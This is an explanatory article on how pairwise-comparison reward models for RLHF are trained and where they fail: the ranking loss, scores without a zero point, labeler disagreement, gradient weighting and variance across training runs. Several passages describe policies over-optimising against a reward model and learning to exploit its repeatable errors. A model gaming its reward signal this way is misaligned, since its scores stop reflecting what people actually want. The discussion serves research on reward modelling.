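# Reward models trained to rank pairs of answers: what they do well and where they fail

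## How a reward model is trained on pairs of answers

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system. For language models, it usually takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people would like better. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to pick the best of several drafts. In both cases, the language model whose answers are scored is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the system that chooses actions.

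The reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person has marked the better answer in each pair, and training adjusts the model to score that answer higher than the other.

### Why comparisons

The method grew out of the difficulty of writing some goals as formulas. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning needs a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward, and nobody knows how to write one for a well-scrambled egg. A designer can write an approximate formula, but the robot will often maximise that reward without doing what the designer wanted. But people can recognise a good result when they see one. In the experiments, which used Atari games and simulated robots, contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds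 each and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The team found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could give each clip an absolute score, and that the system learned just as much from the comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

It is also hard to write a rule that scores written answers. A short program can check whether the final answer to a maths exercise matches the answer key, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such rules are already hard to design for proofs, which can be correct in many different ways. Tone and helpfulness have no answer key. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to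 a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they're busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. Hardly anyone could write a formula for choosing between these answers, though almost anyone could make the choice.

### The pipeline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked out the procedure for language models using the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For each post, they collected candidate summaries from the current policy, the initial fine-tuned model, the original poster and some baselines. Labelers chose the better summary from each pair of candidates. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement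 learning. The steps can be repeated with new summaries from the improved policy. The researchers released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to requests of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was then trained on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scores the answers at that stage.

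The judgments can also come from a model instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to obtain 66,000 preference pairs for the general-purpose part of its reasoning model's training. A reward model trained this way learns another model's preferences, which may not match those of the eventual users.

### The network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from that token and everything before it. When the model writes text, a final layer converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary (128,000 in Llama 3), and those scores determine which token comes next.

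To build a reward model, developers take this network, remove the final layer, and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inside of reward models, describes the replacement as a score head with one row where the old layer had a row for every token. If h is the hidden state, w a list of learned weights of the same length and b a constant, the score is

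r(x, y) = w · h + b

where x is the prompt and y the answer. So the last step is only a weighted sum. Any difference between two answers has to show up in h before it can affect the score.

The reward model computes the score from the hidden state at the last token, which is normally an end-of-text marker. The network processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at that position draws on the whole prompt and answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a few lines of code for this, most of which find the last real token, because programs add padding to short texts to process them alongside longer ones. The network runs once over the prompt and answer and returns the score without generating any text.

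The new layer starts from random weights, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining. Most of the knowledge of language is therefore in place before training on comparisons begins, so a few tens of thousands of pairs can be enough. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size up to 175 billion, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable to train and would have required far more computing power during reinforcement learning.

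### The ranking loss

Training needs a loss, a quantity that is large when the scores disagree with the labels and small when they agree. The one in general use comes from a model of tournaments. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave it its standard form in 1952. Each player i has a strength γᵢ, a positive number, and the probability that i beats j is

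P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player of strength 3 thus beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Positive numbers are awkward for a neural network, whose outputs can have either sign, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, γᵢ = exp(rᵢ). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from the economics of choice, using a model in which a person perceives each answer's value as its true score plus random noise and picks the answer with the higher perceived value. If the noise on each answer is independent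 and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing i over j is exactly σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

A reward model is a function that computes a score, r(x, y), from the text, so it can score an answer that no labeler has ever compared with another. In a tournament, by contrast, a statistician estimates a separate number for each player from that player's matches. Separate estimates would be useless for answers, since most answers appear in only a handful of comparisons and the ones the model will later need to score do not exist yet.

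What remains is to choose the network's weights, and the standard principle for this is maximum likelihood: take the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and has its maximum at the same weights, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Each pair then contributes

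loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This is the ranking loss, which some papers write equivalently as log(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))). It depends only on the margin, the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero point.

If the preferred answer in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 69 percent, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. The derivative of the loss is −0.31 with respect to the preferred answer's score and +0.31 with respect to the rejected answer's score, so the next update pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a weight of 0.31. That weight is 1 − 0.69, the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome.

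If the model instead ranks the same pair wrongly, scoring the preferred answer 0.4 and the other 1.2, the margin is −0.8. The probability of the labeler's choice falls to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17, and the weight rises to 0.69. The pair then has more than twice as much influence on the network as it did when ranked correctly. At a margin of 4, the weight is about 0.02, and the pair has almost no further influence.

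When the network confidently ranks a pair correctly but the labeler picks the wrong answer by mistake, the weight is close to 1, so the mistaken label affects the network nearly as much as any label can. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the human answers at random 10 percent of the time, since people keep making some errors however large the difference in reward is. The losses in the two later papers on language models don't include this assumption.

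The loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same preference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a term from the score difference. The term was larger for clearer preferences, so a clearly better answer had to outscore the other by more. They dropped the term for Llama 3 because it brought less and less improvement as they scaled up.

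### Rankings of several answers

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

Their first idea was to shuffle all these pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Each answer occurs in K−1 of them, so with nine answers the network received up to eight separate updates on the same text, scattered through the training run, and began to memorise it. The remedy was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and process them as one item:

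loss = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) × the sum, over all pairs from the prompt, of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The network now runs once over each of the K answers, and comparing a pair only requires subtracting one score from the other. This saves a good deal of computation. The overfitting also went away, and accuracy on held-out data improved markedly. As the textbook explains, without the division by the number of pairs, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four, just because it generates more pairs.

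In the final recipe, a batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The team discarded ties, which Christiano and colleagues had kept as evidence that the two scores should be equal. The team trained for only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly raised the loss on held-out data. One pass is still the usual practice, and the DeepSeek-R1 team did the same with its 66,000 pairs.

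The Plackett–Luce model is an alternative that uses the whole ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, and so on. With two answers, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What happens to the scores afterwards

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Both OpenAI teams, for summaries and for InstructGPT, used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization and did not hand it the raw score. They subtracted a penalty:

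reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become a thousand times more probable loses about 0.14 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Outside that range, the policy's score can keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

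Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Every request takes more computation, since sixteen candidates require sixteen generated answers and sixteen runs of the reward model. Researchers also like best-of-N for experiments, because they can easily make the selection stricter by raising N. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller N, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by a reward model.

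### Discriminative, generative and implicit reward models

The network with a one-number output layer is called a discriminative reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define it as one that maps its input to a score without generating anything else. The term doesn't specify the training loss. The DeepSeek-R1 team, for instance, trained its safety reward model on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used the pairwise loss for helpfulness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts it as a weakness of all discriminative reward models that they output a score without reasons, so a developer who doubts a score has no explanation to check.

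A generative reward model keeps its vocabulary layer and writes out its judgment. In the simplest version, a developer gives an ordinary chatbot the prompt, two answers and instructions to write a short explanation followed by a verdict for the first answer, the second, or a tie. Other versions are trained further for the task. Reinforcement learning still needs a number, and *RRC* (2026) describes the common workaround of using the probability that the model assigns to the token stating its verdict. In the comparison that *RRC* reports, generative models ranked answers much better than discriminative ones, but using their scores for reinforcement learning gave only marginally better results. The paper attributes this to the models having learned to compare answers, whereas training a policy requires a score for each one.

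An implicit reward model has neither a score head nor a written verdict. It comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who started from the penalised reward above and asked which policy would maximise it. That policy has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

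r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the margin. One can therefore replace the score in the ranking loss with β log(π/π₀) and train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. After training, the same expression gives a score for any answer. To reach the margin of 0.8 from the worked example with β at 0.1, the model must have raised the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the starting model. Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a whole answer is a product over hundreds of tokens.

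### Pairwise accuracy

Reward models of every kind are usually tested on labelled pairs held out from training. Researchers score both answers in each pair and count how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. This share is the model's pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the labelers left out and 72.4 percent for those whose judgments were used in training. Their labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the model matched the choices of a labeler it was trained on about as often as another labeler would have. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 4, even though the ranking loss is much lower for the second.

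## What the score means and what it leaves undetermined

Pairwise accuracy measures whether a reward model puts two answers in the right order, but it doesn't give a single score any meaning. Because of the ranking loss, we can't tell from a score of 2.1 alone whether an answer is good.

### Scores have no zero

Suppose someone adds a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt. The margin becomes

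[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the margin between them, so the loss on every training pair and the pairwise accuracy stay the same. In the worked example above, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and so would −8.8 and −9.6. The b in w · h + b is such a constant. It drops out of every margin, so the ranking loss has no gradient with respect to it.

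No label directly determines the general level of a network's scores on a prompt. That level depends on the starting weights and on what the network learned from other pairs. If the best answer to a tax question scores 4 and the best poem about autumn scores 1, it doesn't follow that the tax answer is better. The size of a margin is meaningful, however, because doubling all the scores would change the predicted probabilities. As long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, a margin of 0.8 means a 69 percent preference for the higher-scoring answer on any prompt.

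Reward model scores are awkward for a developer who wants to keep only the answers above some fixed score, for instance to clean a training set. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) report that their best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be a chosen answer as a rejected one. They advise using such a model only to compare answers to the same prompt.

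*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes creating a zero point by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. C(x) cancels again, and the difference is the log odds that a labeler would prefer the answer to the reference. The subtraction is necessary because the method then applies log σ, a non-linear function, so that improving an already good answer adds less reward. Without the subtraction, the result would depend on C(x). The method requires a reference answer for every prompt, and the strictness of a threshold at zero depends on how good that reference is.

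In reinforcement learning, the constant does not change which answers are best, because the policy has no control over its prompts and the constant raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. With unlimited samples it would vanish from the average update, but with only a few it adds noise. If every score is near 100, for example, the update strongly raises the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual score.

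Proximal policy optimization trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, and this network has to learn C(x) for each prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two reward models with identical information about preferences can therefore lead to different policies. Using the average score of the policy's own answers to the same prompt as the baseline avoids this problem. If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their average is 2, so the update uses +1, 0, 0 and −1. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves these values unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that when the baseline is the policy's expected score, the update contains only differences between pairs of scores.

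Wang and colleagues also used a per-prompt baseline, comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of three other answers to the same prompt. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a language model as judge, their policy scored 85.0, compared with 58.6 for proximal policy optimization. They suspect the gap comes from bias and instability in the latter's learned baseline, but they didn't test how much of it comes from shifts between prompts.

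### The assumptions behind the probabilities

A margin translates into a probability only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain that the model assumes each answer to a prompt has one fixed true value, plus the random noise described earlier, which has the same distribution for all prompts, answers and labelers. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the same argument gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, with a slightly different curve.

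An answer may not have one true value. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and one answer gives working instructions while the other declines. A labeler told to judge helpfulness will pick the first answer, and a labeler told to judge harmlessness may well pick the second. Neither has made a mistake, but the ranking loss treats their disagreement as noise around a single value.

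A single scale also forces the predicted preferences to be transitive and the margins to add. If labelers prefer A to B three times out of four, the margin is log 3, or about 1.1. If they prefer B to C equally often, that margin is also 1.1. The margin between A and C must then be 2.2, so the model must predict that labelers will choose A over C nine times out of ten, whatever they actually do. Group preferences can also form a cycle. If three labelers rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

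Ties cause a different problem, because the usual form of the loss requires one answer to be labeled the winner. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally good answers to a question about the capital of France. If many labelers judged this pair, their choices would split evenly and the best margin would be zero. But a pair usually has only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however arbitrary that label was. This can contribute to oversensitivity, where a model gives clearly different scores to equally good answers. Wang and colleagues gave their labelers no "equally good" option so that they would look for small differences. When they averaged several labelers' judgments, 22 percent of the pairs still came out at zero, and they left those pairs out of training.

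The formula assumes that the share of labelers who choose the lower-scored answer depends only on the margin between the two scores. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some prompts are harder to judge than others, and compares the practice to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Suppose 95 percent of labelers prefer a polite reply to a rude one, while only 60 percent prefer a correct proof to one with a well-hidden fatal error. The fitted margins are 2.94 for the replies and 0.41 for the proofs. Most people would say that the error in the proof matters more, yet its margin is about one-seventh the size. So the margin mixes how much better an answer is with how easily labelers can see that it is better. The paper suggests that a learned variance term might separate the two.

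### When labelers want different things

The assumption of a single scale matters most when labelers fall into groups. Suppose 60 percent of them rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Each labeler is perfectly consistent, and each pair of answers comes up equally often. If A's score is set to 0 for convenience, minimising the ranking loss gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24.

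| Choice | Share of labelers | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model scores B above A, although 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which happens exactly when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons (60 percent against B and 60 percent against C), B wins 70 percent (40 percent against A and 100 percent against C), and C wins 20 percent. An answer with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the order from highest score to lowest must be B, A, C.

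The average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it. With 100 voters, B would get 140 points, A 120 and C 40. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeler's identity. They proved that the ranking loss orders answers by their Borda count if all pairs are equally frequent, data is unlimited and the model can represent any set of scores. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency.

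*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the known faults of this rule. It can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as happens with A here. B is still defensible as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 percent rank A last. It's harder to defend an outcome that depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the dataset, A would win. Labelers could also exploit the rule. If the majority falsely gave the ranking A, C, B, the average win rate of B would drop to 40 percent and A would win with 60.

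Comparisons also don't record how strongly a labeler prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, so it is worth −1 point to each of them and 20 points to each of the others. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 points per user on average, but in four out of five comparisons the user prefers the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score it lower. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking loss does recover the right order if the differences between labelers are random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

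The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent and the combined model in 25.1 percent. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, so it isn't enough on its own.

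One remedy is to have the model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number, and to judge the answer by the low end of that distribution. The better of two versions cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, two points below the ordinary combined model's. The method doesn't require knowing which criterion a labeler used.

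### Whether the ranking loss is necessary

All these assumptions are in doubt, so we need another explanation for why the loss works as well as it does. Sun and colleagues quantify the shortage of comparisons mentioned earlier. One public leaderboard ranked 130 chatbots from an average of over 26,000 matches each. A reward model's training set typically has N answers and only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The network therefore has to apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones.

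They prove that the score differences of a suitable network approach the true reward differences as the number of comparisons n grows, assuming that the text's representation is fixed, the true reward is a smooth function of it, and few comparisons are too one-sided. The main factor in their error bound shrinks as n to the power −(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d), where β describes the smoothness of the true reward, α describes how rare one-sided comparisons are, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 2,000, a realistic size for a small language model, ten times as many comparisons would reduce this factor by less than half a percent. The theorem therefore supports the method in principle, but it doesn't explain why a few tens of thousands of pairs are enough in practice.

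The same paper argues that the probabilities hardly matter, because a developer uses the scores to find good answers and any scores that preserve the true order will do. This is right for best-of-N, since the top answer stays on top. It is less clear for reinforcement learning with the penalty described earlier, because scores with the same order can produce quite different policies. The ideal policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 7, and a margin of 2 multiplies them by about 55.

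If only the order of the answers matters, a simpler method is enough. Sun and colleagues split each pair, mark one answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from a single prompt and answer. The score is the classifier's output before the final sigmoid. It estimates how often an answer wins against typical competing answers, so in the ideal case it would also rank answers by their Borda count. It therefore does not solve the problem of mixed labelers.

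The experiments covered six language models, two datasets and more than 12,000 training runs. A separate "golden" reward model labeled the pairs, with artificial errors in 5 to 38 percent of the labels. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the golden model scored its choice. The classifiers generally did better, but the ranking loss did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. If every pair had a right answer and labelers erred independently at the same rate, the 72.6 percent agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers would mean that each was wrong about 16 percent of the time. But these experiments trained small models on fixed representations, whereas developers usually train the whole network, so the result may not carry over.

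The team also compared answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models substantially, especially when the two answers to the same prompt were very similar. These cross-prompt comparisons would also reduce what the loss leaves undetermined. If an answer to one prompt must outscore an answer to another, the two constants C(x) no longer cancel, and with enough such comparisons only one constant for the whole dataset remains free. But a human labeler would have to decide, for example, whether a recipe answers its prompt better than a piece of tax advice answers another. The golden model could do this instantly, but nobody checked whether its scores were comparable across prompts.

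### Close pairs and distant pairs

The ranking loss also determines how much the network learns from each pair. Its gradient contains the weight from the worked example, which is larger for misranked pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found a second factor that can cancel the benefit. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states of the preferred and the rejected answer. For the weights w of the final linear layer, the size of the gradient is exactly

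(1 − σ(margin)) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The second term is the distance between the two hidden states, and it has nothing to do with whether the ranking is right.

In a hypothetical pair, one answer refuses a request and the other complies. Their hidden states are far apart, at a distance of 30, and the model already ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 0.8. The gradient for the final layer has a size of 0.31 × 30 = 9.3. In a second pair, two programs differ by one character, their hidden states are at a distance of 3, and the model ranks them incorrectly with a margin of −0.8. The gradient for this pair has a size of 0.69 × 3 = 2.1. The correctly ranked pair therefore changes the final layer more than four times as much as the incorrectly ranked one.

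Xie and colleagues show a real pair like the second one, taken from RewardBench. Both programs look for the largest prime factor of n by going through candidates j, but the correct program checks whether j is prime, while the faulty one checks whether n is. Of RewardBench's four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), Reasoning, which consists of maths and code, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. For the rest of the network, the formula gives only an upper bound, but measured gradients there also had correlations above 0.9 with the distance in both models tested, though in one only after some initial training.

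The correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 15, the two gradients in the example become 4.7 and 10.4, so the misranked pair counts for more. The team trained models with 2 and 3 billion parameters on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on Reasoning and by 1.2 to 1.7 points in the average over all categories. With five random seeds on a smaller dataset, the gain was 5.2 points on Reasoning, with an error of 2.1, and 1.5 points in the average over all categories. Accuracy in the other categories hardly changed, which fits the explanation.

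When two answers are close because they are equally good, a forced label is arbitrary, and NormBT's correction amplifies it. The paper acknowledges that noisy data or near-duplicates may need extra handling, and its experiments used data from which pairs with identical ratings had been removed. NormBT also helped in best-of-N tests, but the experiments did not include training a policy with the reward models.

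### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Instead of comparing answers, people can rate each one, and the model can be trained to predict the rating, which is called regression. The resulting score has a zero and a unit. Public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons, so nobody could compare the two methods fairly until Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label on the same answers.

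Their labelers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgments and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labelers still favoured one of them 45.5 percent of the time, so the comparisons contained some information that the ratings lacked.

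The team tried three losses on the comparisons. The first was the plain ranking loss. The second subtracted the strength of the preference (m = 1, 2 or 3) from the difference between the two answers' scores, as Meta had done for Llama 2. The third, their own, multiplied the ranking loss by m. They trained models with each loss from two starting points: Llama 3.1 70B, and a model that had already learned to predict the helpfulness ratings. That ratings model scored 93.0 on RewardBench before any training on the comparisons.

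| Loss on the comparisons | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength subtracted from the margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful, as long as the loss made good use of preference strength, and combining them was slightly better than using either alone. A pair where labelers found one answer much better and the model agrees, with a margin of 1, shows the reason for multiplying. Subtracting 3 from the margin gives −2 and a loss of 2.13, as if the model had ranked the pair wrongly. Multiplying the loss by 3 instead gives 0.94. However, the differences in the table are small, and the team chose learning rates and checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, so some of the gaps may come from that selection.

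The order of training mattered, since training on the ratings after the comparisons gave only 92.2. The team's best model, which reached 94.1 after a further adjustment of its weights, is the one whose scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65. It was first trained on ratings between 0 and 4, but the later training did not preserve that scale.

Preference strength has been less useful elsewhere. Xie and colleagues measured it as the difference between two ratings in an existing dataset. Subtracting this difference from the margin lowered average accuracy by about one point in both of their models. Multiplying the loss by it raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one model and lowered accuracy by 0.4 in the other. They suspect that noise in the ratings is the reason. Wang and colleagues converted their own ratings into pairs, but further training on those pairs left the ratings model at 92.9, no better than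 before.

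## Three senses of variance in reward scores

Papers on reward models use the word "variance" for three different things. The first is the change in a score when the same model scores the same answer again. The second is the disagreement between models from separate training runs. The third, called reward variance in the literature, is the spread of one model's scores over the different answers a policy might give to a prompt. Developers want the first two to be as small as possible, but a policy learns very slowly when the third is close to zero.

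### Scoring the same answer twice

A trained discriminative reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A generative reward model that writes out its reasoning usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same pair of answers can produce different reasoning and different verdicts.

If a judge of this kind prefers the better answer of some pair in 70 percent of its runs, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time. Researchers deal with this by repeating the judgment, which multiplies the computation required. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used Google's language model PaLM 2 as a judge. They sampled eight verdicts for each of the two possible orders of a pair and took the majority. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of generative judges, reports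 averages over three runs. A developer can also make a judge repeatable by always taking the most probable token.

Repeating a judgment removes only the random part of the error. In the example, a majority of three independent runs is right 78 percent of the time. But on a pair where the judge picks the better answer in only 30 percent of its runs, a majority of three is right 22 percent of the time. A discriminative reward model that misjudges an answer will misjudge it the same way every time.

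When training a policy, a repeatable error is worse than a random one. If a phrase randomly raises the score half the time and lowers it by the same amount the other half, the effects cancel over many answers, but if it always raises the score, the policy learns to use it. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the error as random noise in their formulas, but note that it is actually a fixed function of the prompt and answer, which a policy can learn.

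### Training the same model twice

Scores are repeatable only as long as the weights stay the same. Retraining with a different random seed, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples, produces a different reward model. To measure how much these models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. Two of the tasks used preference pairs, for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful chatbot answers. The third trained models to check whether a summary is faithful to its source.

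The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, so nobody could have chosen between them by an ordinary accuracy test. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 percent for helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The differences appeared in best-of-N selection. One reward model picked the best of N summaries, and the others then scored its choice. These are the average scores at the largest size:

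| Number of summaries | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Some gap between the choosing model's score and other models' scores is expected, because the summary it scores highest out of 64 is often one it overrates. Other models' scores reveal the overrating only if those models don't make the same error. With 64 summaries, the choosing model's score is 0.53 higher than that of models with different pretraining, but only about half that much higher than that of models that share its pretraining. So a good part of a reward model's errors comes from pretraining, before any training on preference pairs.

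The models also often disagreed about which answer was best. Given 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs gave the same one the highest score 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for two models from the same run and 6 percent by chance. During reinforcement learning, as a policy trained against one reward model, the models' rankings of its answers became less alike, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. This is distribution shift, in which the preference pairs determine the scores fairly well for familiar kinds of text but not for the text the policy comes to write.

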